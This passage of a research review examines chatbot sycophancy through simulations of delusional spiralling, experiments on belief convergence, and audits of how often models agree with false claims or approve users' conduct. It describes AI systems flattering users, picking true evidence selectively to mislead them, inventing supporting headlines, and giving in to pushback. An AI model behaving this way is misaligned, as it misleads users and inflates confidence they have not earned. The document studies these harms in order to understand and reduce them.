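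Surprisingly, 11.8% of people who used the agreeable chatbot, which was designed to flatter them, found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the default model. Batista and Griffiths report no test of this difference, so it does not show that flattery helps, but it suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the tone. An experiment described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* is consistent with this. Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while their validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

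The default model's confirming examples may not have come from a tendency to flatter. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models play the guesser in Wason's game, and most of the models' test sequences fitted their own current guess. GPT-4o proposed about four sequences that fitted its guess for every one that did not, and found the rule in 11% of games. Prompts that encouraged the models to consider counterexamples raised average success from 42% to 56%. A model with this habit could give a user confirming examples without any tendency to flatter, in which case training it to flatter less would not solve the problem. The parallel is loose, because the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' game was illustrating a rule, not searching for one. Batista and Griffiths offer several explanations, including that the model treats a stated hypothesis as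 a request to verify it, but do not settle on one.

The puzzle is also close to a worst case for confirming examples. Every sequence the chatbot showed obeyed the rule, so participants could discover only that a guess was too narrow, and people tend to make narrow guesses when they see 2-4-6. When a guess is too broad, testing examples that fit it works well. Someone who guesses "even numbers" when the rule is "even numbers going up by two" will try a sequence like 10-4-8 and immediately learn that it breaks the rule.

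### A hundred rounds of conversation

Batista and Griffiths' participants stopped after three rounds. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds, prompted by reports of real users who had become convinced of outlandish ideas. The simulated user starts out 50% confident of some claim, for example that vaccines are safe, and the claim is true. Each round has four steps:

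1. The user states an opinion, saying "safe" with a probability equal to their current confidence that vaccines are safe.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two new pieces of evidence. These might be a headline about a study of vaccines and autism and another about a child's reaction to a flu jab. Each has a 3/5 chance of favouring the true answer and a 2/5 chance of favouring the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence to the user.
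4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The number π sets how sycophantic the chatbot is. With probability 1 − π, it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it accurately. With probability π, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and in the first version of the simulation it may invent a headline to do so. The chatbot isn't designed to promote either opinion about vaccines, and if the user changes their mind, it supports the new opinion.

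A naive user in this model reasons perfectly but assumes that π is zero, and so gives each headline a likelihood ratio of 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5. Eleven more headlines for a claim than against it bring the odds to 86 to 1, just short of 99% confidence, and a twelfth brings them to 130 to 1, or 99.2%. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as the user becoming at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point in the conversation.

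This hardly ever happens with an impartial chatbot. The evidence favours the truth by three to two, and the chance that misleading headlines ever get twelve ahead is (2/3)^12, less than 1%. It happens to half of all users when the chatbot is always sycophantic and free to invent evidence. A user who is 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous might happen to say that they are. The chatbot confirms it, which raises the user's confidence to 60% and gives them a 60% chance of saying so again. A second confirmation raises their confidence to 69%, and a third to 77%. What users happen to say in the first few rounds largely determines what they end up believing, and the actual evidence plays no part.

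Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of π, the proportion of replies that were sycophantic. Even at 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of invention, they also simulated a chatbot that invented headlines at random. It left some users certain of the false answer, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level, because random inventions partly cancel each other out, while inventions that follow the user's last statement accumulate on one side.

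### Misleading users with true statements

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that could choose which of the two headlines to report but could not invent evidence. Fewer naive users spiralled than when the chatbot could invent it, but the rate was again significantly above the impartial baseline at a π of only 0.1.

The simulation's settings show how true statements can mislead a rational user. Both headlines favour the true answer in 36% of rounds (0.6 × 0.6), and both favour the false one in 16%. In the remaining 48%, the headlines conflict, and a sycophantic chatbot reports the one that supports the user's belief. The table gives the chance that a reply supports the true answer.

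| The user has just stated | Impartial chatbot | Always sycophantic, true headlines only | Always sycophantic, may invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| The false answer | 60% | 36% | 0% |

A user who states the false answer therefore hears support for it 64% of the time, although 60% of the evidence is against it and every headline they hear is real. Once a user is more than about 71% sure of the false answer, the replies push them further towards it on average. A user who starts at 50% reaches that point after hearing only three more misleading headlines than accurate ones. If the conversation went on indefinitely, about 15% of naive users would at some point become 99% sure of the false answer, compared with less than 1% with an impartial chatbot.

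Real topics offer far more than two pieces of evidence, which makes selection easier. If the chatbot could choose from ten headlines, at least one would favour the false answer 99.4% of the time. A rule against false statements would then hardly restrict the chatbot, and checking its citations would not reveal the selection, because each would be correct.

Batista and Griffiths' experiment also partly tests selective truth-telling. The confirming chatbot gave users only sequences that obeyed the rule, so it never misinformed them, but they were far less likely to find the rule than users who saw random sequences.

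### Users who expect sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues next considered informed users, who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic but not how much. These users start by treating every level of sycophancy, π, from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, they update their beliefs about both vaccines and the chatbot. Far fewer informed users spiralled than uninformed ones. When the chatbot could invent evidence, they still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, but the rate declined from 0.6 upwards, so moderate sycophancy was more dangerous to them than heavy sycophancy.

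Heavy sycophancy is easier to detect than mild sycophancy because it leaves an obvious pattern. If an undecided user voices each view equally often, an impartial chatbot will agree with them about half the time, and the chance of it agreeing ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. A chatbot that always flatters and may invent evidence will agree all ten times. The user soon recognises this, stops giving its replies any weight and stays near 50% confidence in either view. When π is 0.3, the chatbot agrees about 65% of the time, or six or seven times in ten. An impartial chatbot would agree at least six times in more than a third of ten-reply conversations, so the user needs many more rounds to tell the difference. Meanwhile, they keep learning from the replies, which is rational because most of them are honest.

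A sycophantic chatbot is harder to detect if it reports only true headlines. Even if it is always sycophantic, it agrees with the undecided user only 74% of the time, because sometimes both headlines go against the user. A chatbot that invents headlines agrees just as often when it flatters in slightly under half of its replies. In the simulations, the truthful sycophant misled informed users more often than the inventing one, and its rate of spirals was above the baseline for every π from 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because it is harder to detect.

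These tests work only if the user's stated opinion varies. Someone who says the same thing in every round cannot tell whether the chatbot agrees because they are right or because they said it. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, suggest starting several conversations undecided, leaning slightly one way or the other, and checking whether the chatbot offers conflicting evidence. A user could do this in a few minutes, although people who are already convinced may see no reason to.

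The risk to informed users is limited, though the paper's title rather obscures this. If a user's assumptions about how the chatbot chooses its replies are correct, evidence that favours a falsehood by 99 to 1 can appear at most about once in 99 conversations. So, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible, at most about 1% of informed users who start at 50% will ever become 99% sure of the false answer. Naive users face a risk of up to 50%. Both kinds of user reason perfectly, so most of the danger in the model comes from the naive user's mistaken trust. Chandra and colleagues point out that small increases still matter when a billion people use chatbots. However, a typical informed user with a very sycophantic chatbot just misses out on being corrected, and finishes 100 rounds of talking about vaccines roughly as uncertain as they began.

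How much users allow for sycophancy is therefore crucial. Conlon and Schwardmann argue the opposing case using a model in which users who expect slanted advice correct for the slant and still learn from the advice.

### What changes outside the simulation

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* objects that the simulation is far removed from real use because it reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question. This simplification matters less than it seems, because Batista and Griffiths' derivation allows any number of hypotheses and users still gain confidence without getting closer to the truth. Having only two answers does make the outcome look more dramatic, since a user can't end up slightly wrong.

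The simulation's assumption that new evidence keeps arriving is more doubtful. Each round brings two new headlines, so twelve confirmations are twelve separate items, but real chatbots often restate a reason they have already given. A rational user would give the repetition no weight, and their confidence would level off unless the chatbot kept finding or inventing new points. The level of sycophancy is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50% to 70% for current models, based on tests of how often models gave in to users. Batista and Griffiths, citing the same tests, note that models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

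Outside sources greatly affect how confident a user becomes in a false answer. For a naive user who is already nearly certain of the false answer, each reply from a chatbot that always flatters and can make up headlines adds one confirmation. Each headline the user finds independently removes a fifth of a confirmation on average, because 60% of headlines go against the false answer and 40% support it. The user would therefore have to read five headlines for every reply to stop their confidence from rising. Two are enough if the chatbot flatters half the time, and one or two are enough if it always flatters but reports only true headlines. High rates of delusional spiralling therefore depend on a user who gets little information elsewhere, but a smaller gain in unearned confidence, like Ann's, can happen even to a user who has other sources.

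Ghosh and colleagues reach a compatible result with equations from physics. In their model, the strength of the feedback is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. If the feedback is weak, the user's ordinary scepticism returns their view to where it was. Beyond a threshold, two stable positions appear, one of them delusional, and a slight initial lean can decide which one the user ends up in. Strong enough authentic evidence can still move the user out of the delusional position, but this is harder if the chatbot selects the evidence, because the evidence then adds to the feedback. Since the strength is a product, the feedback has no effect on a user who is indifferent to flattery, however much the chatbot echoes them. The equations are a hypothesis about how minds behave, and Ghosh and colleagues did not fit them to data from real users.

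Outside sources can help only if people consult them, and agreement gives people little reason to. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyse a company that wants its model to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones it advertises. Users don't know how reliable the model is on their own topic, but they can check its answers. A well-informed source's answers will often differ sharply from what the user expected, so a less reliable model can look well informed by exaggerating. If users check every answer equally often, the company's best policy is to make the model exaggerate, which is the opposite of sycophancy. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the best policy makes at least some answers sycophantic, because users are less likely to check answers close to their own view. Cheng and Reshidi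 assume these checking habits rather than measure them. But if people do mostly check what surprises them, they will be least likely to check answers that repeat errors they already believe.

The last simplification is that the user talks only to the chatbot. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) removes it by simulating networks of people who each use a chatbot and are also drawn towards their contacts' views. People in these networks kept the false belief until a few of the best-connected members learned the truth and passed it on, and then the others accepted it too. Much of this result follows from the simulation's assumptions that everyone starts with a bias towards the false belief and that the informed members ignore all pressure to conform. The simulation does show that contact with other people is not enough to correct a false belief if they share a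 starting bias and their chatbots all mirror it.

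## The case that chatbots inform more than they mirror

The naive users in these models go wrong because they treat slanted replies as impartial. The opposing argument is that real chatbots that lean towards their users still mention facts and objections those users had not considered, and that real users who have met flattery before expect it and allow for it. If so, people can leave a sycophantic conversation better informed. Two people who start on opposite sides of a question can then end up closer together, even though the chatbot has sided with each of them.

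Conlon and Schwardmann included a no-chat control, in which people made the same decisions without talking to an AI. Many experiments on sycophancy instead compare an agreeable chatbot with a critical one, which can show that one is worse than the other but not whether either is worse than no chatbot.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

They recruited about 1,500 US adults online in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of thirty. Other economists had put the set together for an earlier study, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick tasks that suited a hypothesis. Seven of the tasks have a right answer, such as working out the tax on an income of $50,000. The others depend at least partly on what the person wants or expects, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund.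 Each decision had four steps:

1. The participant read the problem and said which of two ways they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger little or sending a substantial amount.
2. The experimenters assigned them at random to no chat, a chat with the default model, or a chat with a more sycophantic version.
3. Those with a chatbot talked to it for two and a half to four minutes. A ready-made opening message, which they could edit, described the problem and their leaning.
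4. They made their final decision and rated how sure they were of it.

The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

To measure the slant, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that bear on the decisions and had another language model mark which ones each chatbot raised. Human raters agreed with its marks 79% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another. The default model was sycophantic, giving 63% more supporting than opposing arguments, but more than a third of its arguments went against the user.

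The main outcome is the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. It is measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices in a task usually vary. If the chatbot leads people further in the direction they already leaned, the gap should widen.

| Condition | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user | Gap between opposite-leaning participants |
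|---|---|---|
| No chat | (none) | 1.03 |
| Default model | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic version | 77% | 1.00 |

The default model narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and people on both sides moved. The more sycophantic version lost nearly all of this benefit, but it did not leave people further apart than people in the no-chat control group. The plausible range for that comparison runs from about 0.10 standard deviations narrower to about 0.04 wider, so a large average harm is unlikely.

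Two conversations about a shared fund illustrate the difference. Three people with $3 each can pay into the fund, which grows by a fifth before they split it equally. One participant, who was leaning towards paying in little, talked to the default model. It explained that each dollar they contributed would return only 40 cents to them but that the group would gain, and it suggested a moderate amount. The participant paid in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic version, which praised their past experience as a guide and gave no argument for contributing. That participant paid in nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann chose these conversations as examples, so they show how the chatbots differed but not how often the chatbots changed a decision.

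The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of those the change was at least marginally significant. It widened by a marginally significant amount in only one task, the price people would pay for coffee, which is about what chance would produce across thirty tests.

Part of the reported narrowing is probably an artefact, though. Three of the tasks offer only two options, so any change of choice counts as convergence: someone who leans towards cooperating can only switch to not cooperating. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three tasks with how sure participants were, the narrowing fell to about 0.13, a fairer estimate that is still clearly different from zero.

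Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the result. Most expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% expected it to widen the gap. Only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap as much as it did. Conlon and Schwardmann mentioned sycophancy before asking for predictions, which they accept may have exaggerated the experts' pessimism. Even so, the survey is a good answer to the objection that nobody would have worried about such tasks.

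Most of the experts who predicted a narrowing expected flattery to be so obvious that users would reconsider. If they were right, the more sycophantic version should have narrowed the gap further, but it did the opposite.

### How users could decode slanted advice

Surprisingly, a chatbot that gives five arguments for the user's side and three against moves the user towards the other side. Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users know roughly how far the chatbot leans towards their side and correct for this when they interpret its arguments.

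Suppose Ann thinks an office move will take 10 weeks and Ben thinks it will take 20. A chatbot has evidence that points to 14 weeks, but it shifts its estimate 2 weeks towards the view of whoever is asking, so it tells Ann 12 and Ben 16. Both know it does this, so Ann adds 2 weeks, Ben subtracts 2, and both arrive at 14. If each then gives 14 the same weight as their own estimate, Ann moves to 12 and Ben to 17. They started 10 weeks apart and end up 5 apart, as they would have with a chatbot that told them both 14.

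The decoding fails if the chatbot leans further than they expect.

| Slant | Slant they expect | Ann hears | Ben hears | Ann ends at | Ben ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | | | | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 12 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| 2 weeks | none | 12 | 16 | 11 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 | 18 | 11 | 18 | 7 |
| 7 weeks | 2 weeks | 7 | 21 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 10 |
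| 9 weeks | 2 weeks | 5 | 23 | 8.5 | 20.5 | 12 |

In general, if w is the weight users give to the chatbot's evidence, between 0 and 1, then

change in gap = w × [2 × (slant − expected slant) − original gap]

The 2 is there because the chatbot pushes the two users in opposite directions. The gap widens only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than half of the original gap, which in this example is five weeks. A naive user therefore learns less than an experienced one but still learns something, as long as the slant is moderate. The model also allows for users who are unsure how far the chatbot leans. The less predictable the slant, the less weight they give the chatbot, so they learn less from one that flatters them erratically than from one that does so consistently.

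On this account, the key factor is whether users have had time to get used to a chatbot's slant. They had almost no time to do so with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

This case depends heavily on the assumption that the chatbot adds its slant to an honest estimate. Its replies then still vary with the evidence, so a user who understands the slant can learn from them. If a chatbot only repeated each user's own figure, 10 to Ann and 20 to Ben, they would learn nothing from it, however well they understood it. The chatbot in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that always flatters and may invent evidence is of this kind. The default model in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment evidently behaved differently, since it regularly raised opposing arguments and often supplied useful facts.

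### Whether participants decoded the slant

There is good evidence that participants learned something. On the seven tasks with a right answer, the default model reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap also narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more checkable facts, gave a larger share of opposing arguments or, on tasks with a right answer, mentioned a number close to that answer. It did not narrow more in longer conversations or when the chatbot asked more questions, which is evidence against the idea that participants only benefited from extra time to think. Supporting arguments also did not seem to make participants more willing to accept opposing ones. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that these comparisons between conversations are only correlations.

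The evidence that participants corrected for the slant is less direct. One supporting argument was associated with about as much movement towards the user's original leaning as one opposing argument was with movement away from it. If participants had simply added up the arguments, hearing five supporting and three opposing ones should have made their views more extreme. Their views became more moderate instead, which makes sense if they expected plenty of support and responded only when they heard more or less of it than usual. But counting arguments misses other things the chatbot did. In several of the published conversations, it suggested a middle figure, such as putting 20% of the money into shares, and people who adopt a compromise will converge even if they don't correct for the slant.

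Conlon and Schwardmann also report that the default model narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among people who used it less. They suggest that occasional users are more naive about sycophancy, but their figures fit at least as well with the explanation that occasional users paid little attention to either chatbot. In their model, a naive user who gives the chatbot as much weight as an experienced one should react just as strongly when the slant increases. But when the experimenters made the chatbot more sycophantic, the narrowing fell by 0.23 among frequent users and by only 0.06 among occasional users. Conlon and Schwardmann don't report a test of this difference, so it may be partly noise. Still, occasional users also rated the conversations as less useful, which lends some support to the idea that they paid little attention.

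Other studies differ on whether people notice sycophancy, perhaps because only some had participants look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), raters gave highly sycophantic chatbots sycophancy scores more than two standard deviations above those of less sycophantic ones. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues had 24 students new to machine learning use two chatbots to find faults in a program. One chatbot confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students did worse with the first, but 71% noticed no difference, and on average they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable.

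Bo and colleagues built their sycophantic chatbot to support errors and gave their other chatbot a list of the student's misconceptions, so the comparison provides little evidence about how harmful a default model is. But they did study the people for whom decoding is hardest. Users can subtract a chatbot's slant from its advice only if they have some idea of how large the slant is, and beginners can't easily tell whether a chatbot agrees with them because they are right.

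### What companies supply and what users want

Since decoding depends on users knowing what to expect, it would fail if companies kept making their models more sycophantic. To check for this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their thirty tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three quarters were less slanted than the default model in the experiment, and all were less slanted than the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in slant since 2024.

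This makes it unlikely that the experiment used an unusually honest chatbot. But the comparison covers only first replies, so it can't show whether a model gives in to the user later in a conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann also counted the roughly 27% of first replies with no argument on either side as evenly balanced, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

Participants did not reward flattery, which might otherwise have given companies a reason to add it. After each chat, they rated the conversation and said whether they would like the same chatbot again, knowing that the experimenters would act on some participants' answers. They rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant.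 Their preference for GPT-5.2 over the older GPT-4o was several times as large, so users may be drawn to newer models because they are more capable.

Conlon and Schwardmann infer that companies may already have set flattery near the level users like best. The experiment supports only half of this inference, because no participant tried a chatbot less sycophantic than the default model. They might have liked it more or strongly disliked it.

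Chatbots could also harm people if they were consulted on the questions where flattery misleads most. Participants, however, mostly wanted help with complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and wanted it less for moral ones. The chatbot narrowed the gap at least as much on the tasks where they had asked for help as on the others.

### How far the result reaches

Participants had little invested in their leaning about how to divide $3. They had usually formed it minutes earlier, about a problem they had never seen, and no one's friendships or self-respect depended on it. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that chatbots may confirm people's views more strongly on questions tied to identity, and they mention politics and conflicts between people as likely cases. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for instance, people who discussed a personal conflict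 with a sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right than people who discussed one with a non-sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann reply that comparisons like this leave out people who used no AI. On the moral tasks in their own experiment, where experts had expected the most widening, the gap narrowed by only 0.07, which is not distinguishable from zero or from the result on the other tasks.

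Evidence from politics is mixed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared conversations with six language models to deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue at length with balanced information. The conversations shifted people's political views much as the polls had, which is encouraging if the polls are a good standard. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that comments by liberals and conservatives on one platform moved further apart after the release of ChatGPT, mainly among users whose comments showed more signs of AI writing. But people who ask a chatbot to write up an opinion may post a stronger version of it than they hold, so the comments may have moved further apart than the users' beliefs did.

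People can also converge without getting closer to the truth. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an AI agent and randomly chose which of two defensible options it would favour. The analysts followed the agent in 86% of their analytical decisions, so two analysts with opposite instincts would usually have ended up agreeing if their agents favoured the same option, whichever option that was. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, errors fell on the seven tasks with a right answer, so participants did get closer to the truth on those. On the other 23, convergence might mean that participants learned something, or only that they heard the same conventional advice.

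Confidence rose as well. This may have been justified with the default model, at least on the tasks where participants also became more accurate, but it is harder to defend with the more sycophantic version. On the tasks without a single right answer, participants' confidence in their decisions rose by about 0.20 standard deviations with the sycophantic version, compared with 0.13 with the default model. On the tasks with a right answer, confidence rose by 0.17 with the sycophantic version, but accuracy improved less than with the default model, and the improvement was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between people and tasks. Across all thirty tasks, people who had leaned in opposite directions also moved 0.12 standard deviations further apart in how sure they were that their own side was right, although their choices did not move further apart. This resembles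 Ann's false confirmation, and an experiment that recorded only choices would have missed it.

The conversations were short, and each was about a new topic. The chatbot wrote about 160 words in total, which left little room for a spiral to develop. Conlon and Schwardmann found no change in the effect over the ten tasks, and when they removed the instruction to be brief, the first replies doubled in length without becoming more slanted. This addresses the concern that brevity made the replies less slanted than usual, but the study didn't test what happens when someone returns to the same idea for hours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who used chatbots for three weeks, but mainly measured whom they wanted to turn to for advice and how they felt about other people.

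An average can also hide a harmed minority. Suppose 95% of participants moved 0.15 standard deviations towards the other side and 5% became much more extreme, moving 0.7 further out. The gap would still narrow by about 0.22, the figure Conlon and Schwardmann report. Their closest reply is that the people who use AI most converged more than others, but a small group of susceptible people could still exist among both heavy and light users. If delusional spirals are as rare among wary users as the simulations suggest, they would not show up in this kind of experiment.

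The choice of comparison probably matters most for social updating. Participants in the no-chat control decided alone, so the experiment shows that a sycophantic chatbot can be better than having no one to consult, but not that it can replace someone like Ben. In Batista and Griffiths's comparison, the default model did far worse than examples that did not depend on the user's guess. Both results can be true, because a source can be more informative than no source and less informative than an impartial one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% removed most of the benefit. Lowering it towards 50% might have increased the benefit, but they did not test a share below 62%.

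## How far chatbots agree with their users, and what changes it

Conlon and Schwardmann's default model sided with its users but still gave them plenty of arguments against their view. It is hard to tell whether that is typical, because published rates of sycophancy range from almost no replies to nearly all. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists several rates from earlier studies. In one study, some models matched the user's views, such as their politics, in more than 90% of cases. In another, models switched from their first answer to the user's 58.2% of the time, and in a third they agreed with false claims 63.7% of the time on average. By contrast, one of the models that Hedrih describes affirmed a repeated falsehood in fewer than one reply in a thousand.

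These studies measure different things. A rate of changed answers, for example, includes changes from wrong to right. A more basic problem is that a model sometimes should move towards the user's view.

### When a model should move towards the user

A user's opinion can be good evidence. If Ann tells a chatbot that she thinks her manager is leaving, the chatbot should somewhat raise its estimate of how likely that is, because she knows the office and it doesn't. A test that counts every such change as sycophancy will overstate the problem. Questions like Ann's also have no answer key to show how much change is too much.

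*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from a response to information by asking a model for the same estimate in three ways. The model first estimates how likely an outcome is from the facts alone. The researchers then add that a named third person expects the outcome, and finally replace that person's name with "I". They treat any change in the estimate caused by the third person's opinion as a response to information, and any further change when the opinion becomes the user's own as sycophancy.

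Suppose a model that has heard about the cleared desk puts the chance that the manager will resign at 50%. It raises its estimate to 58% if told that someone called Maria expects this, and to 60% if told that Ann herself does. An ordinary test would count the full ten-point rise as sycophancy, but this measure counts only the two-point difference between the estimates for Maria and Ann.

Atwell and colleagues calculate the shift in log odds:

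sycophancy = log(odds when the user holds the opinion) − log(odds when a third person holds it)

Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing the odds, so the result is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It measures how much more heavily the model counts an opinion as evidence only because the opinion is the user's. The models had to forecast how a conversation would end and judge whether an action was moral and whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable. The table shows what the average shifts for four of the models would mean on a question where the model starts at 50%.

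| Model | Estimate if another person expects the outcome | Estimate if the user expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

GPT-4o mini's answers shifted almost as much toward a stranger's view as toward the user's, so the model was more impressionable than sycophantic. The answers of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, shifted heavily toward the user's view but not toward the stranger's.

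The third person is an imperfect control. Users often know more about their own situation than a stranger does, so giving their opinion some extra weight may be reasonable. But as Atwell and colleagues point out, a user who mentions only Maria's opinion may be hinting that they share it, and then part of the response to Maria is sycophancy too. The first error overstates sycophancy and the second understates it, and nobody knows which is larger.

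The researchers also asked each model for the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule and used them to calculate what it should have concluded. The user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had already shifted its estimate further than those probabilities justified, and usually reduced it when the model had shifted too little. A sycophantic shift therefore doesn't always make a reply less accurate, but any improvement is luck, because the model would have shifted just as readily if the user had been wrong.

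### Agreement about facts

Chatbots' agreement with users is easier to measure on plain facts, because agreeing with a falsehood is always a mistake. In the study that Hedrih describes, Jordan Rodriguez of the University of Arizona and colleagues wrote 100 false statements, ranging from "Cheese is green" to "Coffee stunts your growth". They repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models.

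GPT-3.5, the oldest model, affirmed false statements most often. It affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time they were presented and 18 by the fiftieth repetition, and 12.3% of all its replies were affirmations. Gemini 1.5 Pro affirmed the falsehood in 3.1% of its replies, and the other newer models stayed below 1.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 0.08%, or four replies out of 5,000. Models did somewhat worse on obscure statements, which made up 18% of the prompts and 23.4% of the affirmations. Users are also least able to spot errors on obscure topics.

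These rates may be slightly too high, because the annotators also counted replies that rejected the statement but added another significant falsehood. They may also be too low for real arguments, in which people give reasons instead of repeating themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues tried a series of 33 increasingly forceful prompts that ended in insults. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News) attributes this mostly to the model's sarcastic answers, which the researchers could not interpret reliably.

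International Business Times UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports a much worse result. In research backed by UNESCO and University College London, 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. The two results may be closer than they look, because a model that gives in even once has "eventually agreed". Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed by that standard. But how often a model gives in matters more to most users than whether it ever does, and a user would have to be very persistent or unlucky to see Claude 3.5 Sonnet give in.

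### Agreement about conduct

Chatbots agree far more readily when the question is whether the user behaved well. The most widely quoted figure comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which reports experiments on people and an audit of 11 models. In the audit, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Most readers would take this to mean that if humans approve 39% of the time, models approve about 58%.

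The actual gap is much larger, because the figure is in percentage points. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human replies that took a clear position approved of the user's action 39% of the time. The models' approval rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it.

However, the audit included only replies that took a clear position. It left out replies that were neutral or approved only by implication, for example by helping with a plan without comment, because human annotators could not reliably tell these two apart. These made up most of the replies. The next table includes them, using the counts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

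| Who replied | Clearly approved | Clearly objected | Neither | Approval rate among clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

GPT-4o clearly approved in only about a fifth of its replies, and Mistral 7B did so no more often than humans. But all 11 models objected less often than humans, in between 2% and 7% of replies compared with 19%. This difference probably matters more for belief revision than the difference in approval, because a chatbot can fail to correct a user without praising them.

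The audit also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where the park visitor asked about the rubbish. In each one, the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. When the models had to choose whether the writer was in the wrong or not, they sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Rates ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. When the models could reply freely, the average was 56%.

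These rates limit how strongly a chatbot's agreement can indicate that a user is right. If a chatbot sides with 51% of users who are wrong, the likelihood ratio of its agreement is at most 100/51, or about 2, even if it agrees with every user who is right. The table's figures depend on the same best-case assumption and on the forum's verdicts being correct.

| Test and model | Yes to users who are wrong | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest justified confidence, starting from 50% |
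|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehoods, GPT-3.5 | 12.3% | 8.1 | 89% |
| Conduct, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 5.6 | 85% |
| Conduct, average of 11 models | 51% | 2.0 | 66% |
| Conduct, Qwen | 79% | 1.3 | 56% |

If a user asks Qwen whether they treated a friend fairly, a yes should therefore barely change their mind. On the same assumption, a no would be much stronger evidence.

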